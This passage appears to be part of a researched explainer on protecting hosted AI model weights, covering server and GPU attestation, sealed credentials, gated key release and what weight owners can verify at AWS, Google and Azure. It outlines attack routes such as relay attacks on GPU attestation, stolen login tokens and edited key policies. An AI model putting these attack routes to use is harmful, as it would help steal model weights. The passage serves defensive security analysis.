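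The links between GPUs raise another difficulty. Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a standard format for combined processor and GPU attestation results on Azure (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*), which Kostal updated in July (2026, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*). The May version assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. But a large model split across eight GPUs normally relies on those links for speed, so the proposal doesn't yet cover the usual way of running such a model.

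### When one accelerator fails

Take a server with eight GPUs and use two-digit measurements, as in the earlier toy examples:

| Component | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | 53 | 53 | Pass |
| BMC | 18 | 18 | Pass |
| GPUs 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 | 64 | 64 | Pass |
| GPU 5 | 64 | 39 | Fail |
| GPU switches | 25 | 25 | Pass |
| Network cards | 72 | 72 | Pass |

GPU 5 is a genuine chip running an old firmware version with a known vulnerability. Its certificates are valid, its firmware has NVIDIA's signature, and it has correctly signed the fresh random number, so only the comparison with the policy reveals the problem.

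A verifier that checked only the host processor would have approved this server. If the server then loaded a 700 GB model, about 88 GB of the weights would have gone to GPU 5.

The other seven GPUs could probably do useful work, but Google's rule keeps the whole machine out of service, which is sensible because GPU 5 is still connected to the rest of the server. If hundreds of machines failed the same way after a GPU update, Google would halt the update. If only this one failed, the repair system would try reinstalling the software.

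If a technician replaces GPU 5 with a new card that reports 64, the server still fails attestation because the policy contains the old card's hardware identity. Google's management software has to record the new part, sign a new policy and revoke the old one.

### Proving that the chips share a machine

A more capable attacker could make the same server pass. The attacker moves the genuine GPU 5, with approved firmware, to another machine and puts a tampered card in its slot. The compromised BMC forwards the verifier's request to the genuine GPU, which signs a response with the correct identity, measurement and random number. The policy's location entry doesn't help, because it comes from Google's inventory and not from a measurement by the GPU.

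*TEE Anchor* (2026) calls this a proxy or relay attack. In its version, the attacker gets a genuine report from a machine on their own premises and presents it alongside the public certificates of a trusted organisation. The verifier can't tell that the report and certificates belong to different machines. The October 2025 article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes a working case in which attackers could borrow a valid report from another GPU, because nothing in an NVIDIA GPU's report tied it to a particular virtual machine.

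A signature proves possession of a key, but the chip holding that key could be far from the server. Timing the reply may not reveal the distance, because signing is slow compared with the time a signal takes to travel. A kilometre of optical fibre adds about 10 microseconds to a round trip, so if a chip's signing time varies by one millisecond, that variation could mask the delay from a relay 100 km away. DMTF notes that components differ greatly in the time they need for cryptography.

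Encryption solves part of the problem. A confidential virtual machine and a GPU can agree on session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. If the virtual machine sends weights only through a session with the attested GPU, a tampered card in the middle receives only encrypted data. This is good protection against a rogue card, but it depends on trustworthy software in the virtual machine. It also doesn't help if the genuine chip is on an attacker's workbench, because the weights go to that chip wherever it is.

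Other designs link the reports. CENSUS had to build this link itself because Intel's service for combined processor and GPU attestation did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. CENSUS's server put the hash of a certificate in the processor's report, and the client accepted the GPU's result only over a connection protected by that certificate. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) goes further by placing the GPU's report inside the processor's signed report. The available field in the processor's report holds only 64 bytes, so it would have to carry a hash of the GPU's report. This stops anyone from later matching the processor's report with a different GPU report. It proves that the virtual machine had the GPU's report, but not that the GPU was in the same server.

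*Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties a virtual machine to the physical host it runs on. The verifier compares the virtual machine's measurements with those in the host's TPM, which the cloud provider vouches for, so an attacker can't combine valid reports from two hosts. The method is meant to work even if the provider's hypervisor is malicious, but each of the eight GPUs would still need a link of its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) presents a protocol for attesting a client application. The protocol also uses TPM signatures over attestation evidence, and the paper verifies it with Tamarin.

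Many rented GPUs offer customers no attestation. For these, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach each region of its memory. The pattern is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint, and network timing gives a rough location. A customer could use these measurements to detect that the provider had swapped the GPU, but they give no information about firmware or about which other chips are in the server.

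Kostal and colleagues propose a format with an entry for whether all the attested parts are "provably bound to each other". The entry can be true, false or unknown, and a verifier may leave it out. The researchers also assume that nobody adds a GPU after the check, because the result describes the machine only at that moment.

For now, the most practical evidence that the chips share a machine is an inventory like Google's, made when technicians assemble the server and updated at each repair. It works well for an operator that controls its buildings and staff, but anyone outside the company has to trust that the inventory is accurate.

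## Withholding credentials and weight keys from machines that fail

A server whose measurements fail the policy check is still switched on, connected to its neighbours and able to run whatever the attacker installed, so the check alone protects nothing. It becomes useful when the provider releases certain secrets only to servers that pass. A server starts each boot without these secrets, such as the key that identifies it to other machines or the key that decrypts a model's weights. An altered server may still have working GPUs, but it can't decrypt the weights it would need to run the model.

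In sealing, the secret is on the machine in encrypted form, and the machine's security chip decrypts it only if the boot measurements match. In gated release, the secret is elsewhere, and a remote service sends it only after checking the machine's attestation. In the first toy example, the machine's register should read 53 after boot but reads 91. Its chip will not decrypt a secret sealed to 53, and a key service that requires 53 will not send the secret.

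Sealing needs no network connection, which is useful if the machine needs the secret to join the network. But whoever seals the secret has to choose the acceptable measurements at that time, perhaps months before a given boot. A key service applies whatever policy is current, can log every request, and can stop releasing a key as soon as somebody finds a flaw. However, no new server can load the model while the service is down, and anyone who takes over the service may get the keys.

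### Google's sealed machine credentials

Every production machine at Google has a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine that can't use its own private key is cut off from the rest. Google seals this credential whenever it changes a machine's software:

1. The automation system starts the update and tells the credential service which versions it intends to install.
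2. The credential service requests a sealing key from the machine's Titan chip. Titan will use this key only if the machine boots those versions.
3. The service compares the policy attached to the returned key with the intended versions. If they match, it issues a new credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the encrypted copy goes onto the machine's disk.
5. At each later boot, Titan decrypts the credential only if the measurements satisfy the policy.

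Step 3 prevents a compromised machine from returning a key with a looser policy, for instance one that accepts any operating system. Copying the encrypted credential to another server doesn't help an attacker either, because it is bound to one Titan chip.

If researchers find a vulnerability in version A of the operating system's kernel, Google replaces credentials as it does after a Titan flaw, binding the new ones to the patched version B and revoking the old ones. Revocation is essential because an attacker who kept a copy of the old encrypted credential could boot the machine into version A again. Titan would then correctly decrypt the credential, and it would be useless only because other machines reject it.

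A key that decrypts weights can't be revoked the way a credential can, because decrypting a file doesn't require checking a revocation list. If an operator had sealed the weights key to version A, a machine that went back to A could still recover the key and read the old file. The operator would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete every old copy, and could do nothing about copies that somebody had already taken. Sealing therefore suits credentials better than weight keys, at least where a remote service is available.

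### Job credentials and storage keys

A sealed credential gets a Google machine onto the production network. To receive customer work, the machine also needs short-lived LOAS credentials, which Google sends over a secure connection after the machine passes attestation.

Google requires these credentials for any meaningful job action that involves a networked service, and they carry the privileges the job needs. Reading a weights file from network storage presumably counts, so a machine that failed attestation would lack permission to fetch even the encrypted file. The credentials' short lifetime also limits how long a stolen one is useful.

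Google separately controls the release of the keys that encrypt stored data. It never keeps these keys persistently on the machines the drives are attached to. A key management service holds them, and Google says that with Caliptra, their release can also depend on a machine's hardware identity and firmware integrity. A storage server with unintended firmware gets no key, so its drives remain unreadable.

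This is the closest that Google's published documents come to attestation-gated weights, since large model files sit on storage like this. But the condition applies to the storage server, not to the GPU or TPU server that will run the model. A storage server whose firmware meets the condition will decrypt the file for any client with permission to read it. Google's text also describes what Caliptra allows and predates the first Caliptra chips, so it is uncertain how many of Google's storage keys carry this condition today.

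### Failed servers at AWS and Azure

AWS uses sealing inside the server, so a Nitro Controller with altered firmware can't finish booting, and AWS removes the server from service. The Nitro Cards carry all the server's storage and network traffic, so a server in this state can't fetch a weights file.

The cards also encrypt and decrypt stored data. AWS says the storage keys appear in plaintext only in the cards' protected volatile memory, where neither its operators nor customers' code can reach them. This protects the keys well, but the cards deliver decrypted data to the host. A weight owner who wants the file to stay encrypted in host memory has to add a second layer of encryption with a different key.

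AWS's description of the Nitro components mentions no remote service that checks a server's measurements before sending it storage keys. The decision to release the keys seems to take place inside the server, between the Controller and its TPM.

Azure combines gated release with sealing. If a host passes the Host Attestation Service's checks, a certificate service issues it credentials, which it uses to obtain further permissions one at a time. Microsoft seals these credentials to the host's identity and to specific values in its TPM registers. An attacker who intercepts them on the network can't decrypt them, and neither can the host if it restarts with different software.

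Azure's admission rule applies to repaired machines as well as new ones. Microsoft says thousands of its hosts go through reboots, operating system refreshes or repairs every day, and each has to pass the check before it rejoins the fleet. If a technician altered a server's firmware during a repair, the server would therefore fail the check, as long as the measurements covered the altered component.

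### From storage to the accelerator: an illustration

The path below is illustrative and doesn't describe any one provider's system. It combines a provider's admission check with the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The design uses an enclave, a program or virtual machine whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the server, including the operating system.

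The owner of the 700 GB model from earlier, which is split across eight GPUs, encrypts the weights with a data key. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. This is called envelope encryption. The owner can then keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage, and control access to the weights by controlling who gets the decrypted data key, which is typically only 32 bytes.

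An attacker has altered the server's boot firmware, so its register reads 91 where the provider expects 53.

| Step | Check that applies | What happens on the altered server |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The encrypted file sits in cloud storage | Storage permissions, with no boot check | No change; anyone with permission can still copy the encrypted file |
| 2. The server boots and applies to join the fleet | Sealed credential or host attestation | It gets no credential and no job, so the path normally ends here |
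| 3. The server copies the file into host memory | Job credential | It has none; if it gets the file some other way, it has 700 GB of unreadable data |
| 4. The enclave requests the data key | The key service checks a signed, fresh attestation | The service sends no key, provided that the attestation covers the altered firmware |
| 5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected host memory | No new check | It has no key to decrypt them with |
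| 6. The enclave encrypts the weights again and sends each GPU about 88 GB | Attestation of each GPU | It has nothing to send |
| 7. Each GPU decrypts its share into its own memory | No new check | The GPUs receive no weights |

At step 4, the host's ordinary software carries the messages between the enclave and the key service, and an attacker may control that software. The enclave therefore generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The key service verifies the attestation, decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key. The host carries this reply but can't decrypt it. The host also can't substitute its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

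The condition in step 4 is easy to miss. In a rented virtual machine, the attestation that reaches the key service often describes the virtual machine's own boot, while the provider's admission check in step 2 examines the physical host. With Azure's confidential virtual machines, for example, Microsoft says that a report from the AMD processor goes to its attestation service at every boot, with measurements of the virtual machine's firmware. If the measurements are correct, the service issues a token that releases the keys for the virtual machine's disk and virtual TPM. This gated key release is automatic, but the measurements don't cover the BMC's firmware or the host's network card.

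Now suppose that the host is clean and only one GPU has altered firmware. Steps 2 to 5 could all succeed if the provider's admission check doesn't cover GPUs. The enclave would then have to catch the problem in step 6 and send nothing to any of the eight GPUs, since they run the model together. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of their design, so a real system with eight accelerators needs further protection.

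An accelerator that has its own protected environment and can attest directly to the key service can receive the data key itself, so host memory never holds readable weights. If an accelerator has neither feature, the enclave has to send it unencrypted weights over PCIe, a method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight". If nothing attests the accelerator at step 6, the owner depends on the provider's admission check to detect altered accelerator firmware.

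### What providers and laboratories say about hosted weights

No major cloud provider or AI laboratory appears to have stated publicly that it releases a hosted model's weights only to machines that pass host attestation. Several have published designs that would impose this restriction.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of a reference architecture for running encrypted models in confidential virtual machines, states the rule most explicitly. An implementation must release the model key only after fresh evidence matches policy. The evidence covers the processor, the GPU, and the virtual machine's image, launch settings and firmware state. The system must also "fail closed", meaning that a failed check leaves the key withheld. In the same architecture, the model provider delivers the weights fully encrypted to an environment that the customer controls. The design isn't evidence that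 any particular cloud follows it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar system for the company's models. A small loader program runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that handles decrypted weights. A TPM measures each stage of the boot, and a key server can check these measurements and release decryption keys only if they show that the recipient is secure. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

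This post presents early research and says it is too soon to predict what Anthropic will build. It also says Anthropic will, for now, rely on its compute providers for physical and hypervisor security. So even in the proposed system, part of the assurance would come from the providers' own checks on their hosts.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls it already uses on model weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and a rule that keeps weights out of unapproved cloud storage. Host attestation isn't on the list. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the next report, also counts ten controls, none of them host attestation, and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six. These omissions are only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use attestation, because a partly redacted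 list of "notable" controls can easily leave something out.

There are signs that Anthropic is working on withholding credentials and weight keys from machines it runs itself if they fail attestation. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security*, a job advertisement, seeks an engineer to design secure boot and attestation systems for bare-metal infrastructure. In October 2026, Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of data centres to a set of goals due by July 2027, because its own data centres and bare-metal deployments are growing. Both documents suggest that the work is unfinished, and they say little about Claude models on other companies' clouds.

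Anthropic also serves Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure, but outsiders can't tell whether servers on these platforms must pass a boot check before receiving the key to Claude's weights. On the forum LessWrong, Habryka questioned whether Anthropic met its own security commitments when its models ran in other companies' data centres. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that its ASL-3 protections, the security standard for its more capable models, covered every cloud environment, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

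In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed keeping model weights encrypted until they reach a GPU, and allowing only GPUs belonging to authorised parties to decrypt them. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported this as one of six measures the company was proposing, not as something it already did.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the systems the company was running in 2024, including key management services that give secrets only to authorised workloads and users. An authorised workload could still be running on a machine with altered firmware, unless authorisation depends on attestation. In a May 2025 document on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI goes a little further and promises "hardware-backed security" for every model deployment, but the phrase could refer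 to attested boot, encrypted memory, or the physical keys that staff use to log in.

Cohere, a smaller AI company, documents an attestation check in a product for hosting models. According to its *Security Model*, the check detects substituted or altered code and blocks the customer's connection. This protects customers' prompts from a fake or tampered server, but it doesn't govern which machines can decrypt Cohere's weights.

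The strongest evidence about how hosted weights are protected is indirect and comes from fleet-wide rules. Google, Microsoft and AWS all keep servers that fail their boot checks away from customers' work. A model that runs on ordinary production servers in these clouds should fall under the same rules, so a server with altered boot firmware would probably never be able to request weights.

That inference doesn't settle whether the rules cover the firmware on every accelerator, whether a provider makes exceptions for specialised AI clusters, or whether the weights key itself depends on attestation. If the key doesn't, an attacker might not need an admitted server.

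### Other routes to the same key

Attestation protects a model's data key only if every rule for releasing the key requires attestation. Suppose a key service releases the key to an enclave whose measurement is 53, and also to any member of the operations team who logs in, so that the team can restore the model in an emergency. An altered server reporting 91 can't get the key under the first rule. But an attacker who has stolen a team member's login token can get it under the second, and can then use it on any computer that has a copy of the encrypted file.

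An attacker who can edit a key's access policy doesn't need an existing loophole in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's AWS account at the company that owns the model. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and changes its policy to grant themselves access. The key service then decrypts whatever they request. The attack doesn't involve the data centre's servers, so it would work even if every one of them had booted correctly.

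Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several other routes that an attacker could use:

- An old enclave has a security flaw, but nobody has removed its measurement from the approved list. The attacker starts the old version, obtains the key legitimately and then exploits the flaw.
- The key service accepts an enclave running in debug mode, which lets the host's operator look inside it.
- The key service checks the signature on the attestation incorrectly, so a malicious enclave passes.
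- An unencrypted copy of the weights remains in storage from the end of training, so no key is necessary.
- The key service belongs to the cloud provider, which has physical and network access to it and could bypass the policy.

The owner can deal with the last of these only by choosing who runs the key service. NVIDIA accepts a similar limit in its own architecture, which its *Trust & Threat Model* says doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

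Other precautions can make these routes harder to use. The white paper recommends logging every decryption and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Keeping the service offline could work for a model that loads a few times a month, but a popular model that starts on new servers throughout the day would need it online almost constantly.

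Anthropic's existing controls also help. A second employee has to approve access to weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the login is valid, so an attacker can't use a stolen token from elsewhere. But a machine's network location doesn't show what it booted, so an altered server inside the approved network would still pass the location check.

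The people who run Google's key services can't log in to the control systems to retrieve key material. Google keeps the root keys for most services either offline in safes or in the memory of several machines that must agree before anyone can use the keys. This reduces the number of people who could bypass attestation, though customers have to trust Google's account of these controls.

The strictest approach is to have no outside key service. The enclave generates the key, and the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's report on securing model weights requires this for models that must withstand theft by well-resourced states. The approach is awkward to operate because some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may have to stay in the encrypted memory of an enclave that never shuts down.

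## What the owner of the weights can verify

In their internal systems, Google and Azure write the attestation policy, run the verifier and act on the result. An AI company whose weights run on their servers normally sees none of the evidence. It knows from published documents that a policy exists, but can only assume that the server running its model has passed.

Cloud customers can get attestations too, and AWS has offered them for AI servers since September 2025. But these mainly describe the customer's own software, not the physical machine it runs on.

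### Host attestation and guest attestation

A rented virtual machine depends on two boots. The provider's physical server, the host, starts its BMC, boot firmware, network cards and hypervisor. Later, the customer's virtual machine, the guest, starts its own virtual firmware, boot loader and operating system. Host attestation covers the first boot, and guest attestation covers the second.

Suppose an intruder has altered the firmware of the host's BMC, so its measurement no longer matches the expected value. The virtual machine still boots exactly the software the weight owner chose, so it reports the measurement the owner expects, and the owner's key service releases the key to the weights. The provider's own checks should have caught the altered firmware, but if they missed it, the owner has no evidence that anything is wrong.

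Guest attestation is still useful because many attacks happen inside the guest. For example, it can expose an altered machine image or an instance that a rogue employee of the AI company launched to run a program that copies weights.

The owner's ability to verify also depends on who runs the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between renting infrastructure, where the AI company builds its own service on the provider's machines, and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, where the provider offers the model through its own interface. A company that rents machines chooses the software and can require attestations from it. With a cloud service, the provider may control the virtual machine as well as the host, so the owner can probably verify only what its agreement with the provider allows.

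### NitroTPM and AWS instance attestation

NitroTPM gives an instance, AWS's term for a rented machine, its own TPM. It became generally available in May 2022 (AWS, *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot*, 2022). NitroTPM derives its root of trust from the Nitro Security Chip (Chandrashekar, *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2*). When AWS creates an instance, it installs the permanent key that identifies that instance's NitroTPM.

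In September 2025, AWS (2025) added a service called EC2 instance attestation, which covers "instances with AI chips and GPUs". Until then, customers could configure an instance to lock out their own administrators, but couldn't verify that a particular instance had that configuration. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how the service works:

1. The customer builds a machine image and records reference measurements of its software and settings.
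2. The customer starts an instance from that image.
3. The instance obtains an attestation document from NitroTPM with its actual measurements and a public key that the customer supplies.
4. The instance sends this document to AWS's key management service (KMS) along with a request to decrypt something, such as the data key for a model.
5. KMS compares the measurements with the conditions in the key's policy. If they match, it sends its reply encrypted with the public key from the document.

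A customer's key policy can therefore require guest attestation. The customer can also use a verifier other than KMS, because AWS says the attestation document can prove an instance's state to any party.

How strict the policy is depends on which measurements it checks. AWS recommends registers 4 and 12 for an ordinary boot, or register 7 for secure boot. By TPM convention, register 7 records the secure-boot settings and signing keys, not the exact image. The owner can therefore sign a routine update without changing the policy, but an older signed image with a known flaw could also pass. An owner of valuable weights might prefer to check the boot code as well and update the policy with each release.

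KMS also does not require attestation by default. If a customer creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the customer's account full access, including permission to decrypt without attestation.

The service seems most useful when a model runs in another customer's account. Suppose an AI company licenses a model to a bank, which runs it on instances rented from AWS. Before releasing the weights, the AI company could require proof that an instance runs an approved image that doesn't allow interactive login. The bank's administrators could then start and stop the instance but not log in and copy the model. AWS acts as a third party between two companies that don't fully trust each other.

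NitroTPM attestation does much less for an owner worried about AWS itself. AWS designed the security chip, wrote the hypervisor, installed NitroTPM's key, and usually runs the key service. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a security firm's analysis of a related product that isolates part of an instance, notes that users must assume the hypervisor behaves correctly. The same assumption appears to apply to NitroTPM.

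The reference measurements for an AWS instance cover the software and configuration in the customer's image. AWS doesn't describe a measurement of the firmware on a GPU or Trainium chip, so an instance could pass attestation with altered accelerator firmware unless AWS's own checks caught it.

### Google and Azure: who controls the evidence

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* classifies its confidential virtual machines by who controls the measurements. In a "software attested" machine, Google controls both the virtual firmware that takes the measurements and the virtual TPM that stores them. A "hardware attested" machine relies on dedicated hardware from AMD or Intel that Google does not control.

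| Service | What records the guest's boot | Whose word the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS NitroTPM | A TPM that AWS provides | AWS |
| Google with AMD SEV | Google's virtual TPM | Google |
| Google with AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's secure processor for the virtual firmware, Google's virtual TPM for later stages | AMD, then Google |
| Google with Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module for every stage | Intel |
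| Azure confidential machines on AMD | AMD's processor for the virtual firmware | AMD, at least for that stage |

An attacker who controls Google's hypervisor can't forge a report from the AMD or Intel hardware. But on an SEV-SNP machine, that protection covers only the launch measurements, because the hypervisor manages the virtual TPM that records the boot loader and operating system. On a TDX machine, it covers those later stages too, because Intel's module records them.

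By Google's definition, NitroTPM would not count as hardware attested. It has a physical chip behind it, but AWS controls that chip.

According to Google Cloud, the certificates used in hardware attestation also identify the host's physical processor and the versions of its microcode and security firmware. A customer could refuse a host whose processor lacks an important patch, but would still learn nothing about the host's BMC or network cards.

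The customer can also check the hash of the virtual firmware against a statement signed by Google. A match shows that the firmware came from Google and that nobody has altered it since, but the customer still has to trust that Google wrote it properly.

Customers can use Google's verifier, Intel's, or one they build themselves. Google Cloud describes two ways to connect a verifier to a key service. In the "passport" model, the virtual machine gets a signed result from a verifier and presents it to the key service. In the "background check" model, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the key service, which chooses a verifier and forwards the evidence to it. The background check model suits a cautious weight owner better, because whoever runs the key service decides what evidence to require and who checks it.

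For Azure's confidential virtual machines, Microsoft's attestation service is the verifier, even though the evidence comes from AMD's processor.

None of the processor reports covers the firmware on a GPU. Confidential computing on GPUs would add a separate report signed by the GPU and prevent the host's software from reading weights in the GPU's memory. Google's hardware-attested options use AMD and Intel processors, and its overview describes no equivalent root of trust in a TPU.

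### NCC Group's review of Nitro

An independent reviewer might inspect the host for a customer who can't. AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of Nitro, and NCC Group published its report in May 2023.

*Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German version of the report, examines seven claims by AWS about its own staff's access to customer data. AWS says its employees can't log in to the hosts or read customers' encrypted data there, and can manage hosts only through a fixed set of administrative commands that can't reach customer content. It also says that every use of these commands requires authorisation and is logged, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

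Redford and Kuan found that Nitro's design fully supported all seven claims. They identified useful safeguards, such as credentials that expire quickly and quotas on how many machines an administrator could affect by misusing authorised access. They concluded that a malicious administrator or developer could not slip unauthorised functions into the system.

NCC Group's review covered much less than the security of Nitro as a whole. It did not assess the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, or the cards' firmware and software, which include most of the components that carry out the boot checks. Physical security was also outside the scope, so Redford and Kuan considered secure boot as part of the design, but not how well it would withstand a physical attack.

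NCC Group interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal design documents, but it didn't test the system or examine how AWS had implemented particular components. Redford and Kuan say they can't guarantee that the implementation matches the design or that AWS's information was accurate.

Some later descriptions claim more for the review than it supports. Liguori's AWS blog post, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the finding accurately and lists the seven claims. But Wilson says in 2026 slides that NCC Group affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", which is too broad. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders struggle to verify how a provider implements its limits on staff access, then cite the NCC Group review as verification for Nitro, although a design review can't verify implementation.

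NCC Group's report on the 2023 Nitro design can't show the state of a particular server on a particular day. If new firmware in November 2026 had a bug that caused some Nitro Cards to skip a check, the report wouldn't reveal the bug or identify the affected servers. Attestation can identify what a server booted this morning, but it can't establish that the design is sound. OCP SAFE helps connect reviews to attestation by publishing the hash of the reviewed firmware, but NCC Group reviewed no firmware here, so it had no hash to publish.

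NCC Group also assessed Google's Confidential Space, a service for running attested programs, in the summer of 2022. It later reviewed Amazon EKS, a managed version of Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* reports that NCC Group found "no architectural gaps" that would directly compromise AWS's claims. This was another architecture review, and most of the claims concerned the control plane, which directs the worker machines, whereas a model's weights would be on the workers.

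Wilson also lists a 2026 white paper on the Nitro Isolation Engine that is open for public review. The white paper and the machine-checked proofs are stronger evidence of how virtual machines are separated than interviews are. But a proof about the code doesn't show a customer whether a particular host is running it.

### The case for relying on the provider

Providers can reasonably argue that most customers are safer if the provider does the checking. A provider can apply the same rules to every server, including those rented by customers who don't know about attestation. It has the inventory of parts, knows which firmware it is installing, and can quarantine a machine before anyone rents it. A customer doing the checking would need frequent updates to the list of approved firmware, and a mistake could block a healthy server or admit a bad one.

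Google Cloud warns of a similar problem even for guest measurements, because policies based on exact register values need constant maintenance. A weight owner checking thousands of hosts, each with many firmware components, could spend a lot of time investigating harmless failures.

The provider also controls things that no attestation measures. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor, and that AWS escorts visitors and regularly audits its records of employees' access. Outside auditors examine AWS's facilities and processes for certifications. Wilson adds that AWS's restrictions on operator access are legally binding because they are in its service terms.

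Redford and Kuan also point out that AWS has no business reason to give its employees access to customer data and has good reasons to prevent it. A cloud provider caught stealing a customer's model would presumably lose far more than it gained.

Wilson's slides also say that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". This is true, since an owner who relies on an Intel report instead of AWS's assurances has to trust Intel.

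### The case for the owner holding the keys

Contracts and incentives work best against deliberate misconduct by the provider. They help less if an intruder takes over the provider's systems or a single employee ignores the provider's interests. Damages also can't undo the theft of a model, but an owner who holds the key to the weights can at least refuse to release it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, proposes that the model owner keep the encryption keys in its own hardware security modules and release them only after remote attestation. The consortium says attestation offers "technical guarantees rather than mere contractual assurances". Its members sell confidential computing products, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

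In the Confidential Computing Consortium's account of its 2026 summit, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described moving some of the company's most sensitive services, including payment processing and the signing of login tokens, into confidential computing. The purpose was to protect Microsoft's data from its own infrastructure. If Microsoft wants this protection from its own hosts, an outside customer has at least as much reason to want it.

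Running a key service outside the cloud is difficult. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the owner must secure the service's connection to the cloud, protect the keys, and write code that validates attestations correctly. A small AI company could easily do these tasks worse than AWS.

Moving the key service also doesn't change who produces the evidence. The table below compares three ways to release a weights key, all of which rely on guest attestation.

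| What goes wrong | AWS's key service, AWS's evidence | Owner's key service, AWS's evidence | Owner's key service, Intel's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder takes over the owner's AWS account and edits the key policy | The intruder gets the key | The key stays safe | The key stays safe |
| A malicious hypervisor forges the guest's measurements | The key goes out | The key goes out | The forgery fails |
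| The host's BMC has altered firmware that the provider missed | The key goes out | The key goes out | The key goes out |

The first row is a good reason for an owner to run its own key service even if it trusts AWS completely. In the second, an owner worried about the provider also needs evidence the provider can't forge. In the third, encrypted guest memory might limit what the altered BMC could read, but detecting the alteration still requires host attestation.

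An owner could close part of this gap if the provider passed on signed reports from the host's security chips or let an independent auditor run a second verifier. The owner wouldn't need access to every internal system, but the provider would have to disclose some hardware and firmware details that it may consider sensitive. The owner would also still rely on the provider's inventory to know which chips belong to which server.

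*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that runs a language model on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 and combines their attestations. This moves the root of trust from one company that controls the whole system to several parties that a user can verify independently. It helps with the processor and GPU, but the server also contains other components.

### What RAND and the AI laboratories recommend

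The best-known recommendations for protecting weights are in a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which defines five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for the top two levels. The protected environment should resist physical attacks, run only audited, signed code, and generate its own encryption key. On this view, the provider's contract and a design review would not be enough for the most dangerous models.

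*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgements list security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that inclusion doesn't imply endorsement.

The draft puts the root of trust in the accelerator. Each accelerator must measure its boot so that a remote party can verify its firmware, and be able to block the host from reading its memory. Links between accelerators must be encrypted. The organisation must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and produce valid attestations. These tests are a useful addition to attestation because they let the organisation check whether the security features work.

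Thiergart and colleagues say current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host processor, whereas under the draft the accelerator would control them. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

In addition to attestation, the draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, copying out a 700 GB model would take about 81 days, even if every server inside had been compromised. The limit would have to leave enough capacity for the model's legitimate output, which might be difficult for a popular service.

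Anthropic's position is between the provider's case and RAND's. For now it relies on its cloud providers for physical and hypervisor security, but it is exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and run independent key servers. It has asked hardware designers to build confidential computing into their chips, since a root of trust attached to the accelerator would reduce how much of the surrounding system its owner has to trust.

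RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes running trained models in purpose-built facilities, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. This is a more drastic step than getting better evidence from an ordinary cloud. RAND says organisations could build such facilities now with proven technology. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

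## Physical tampering and supply-chain attacks

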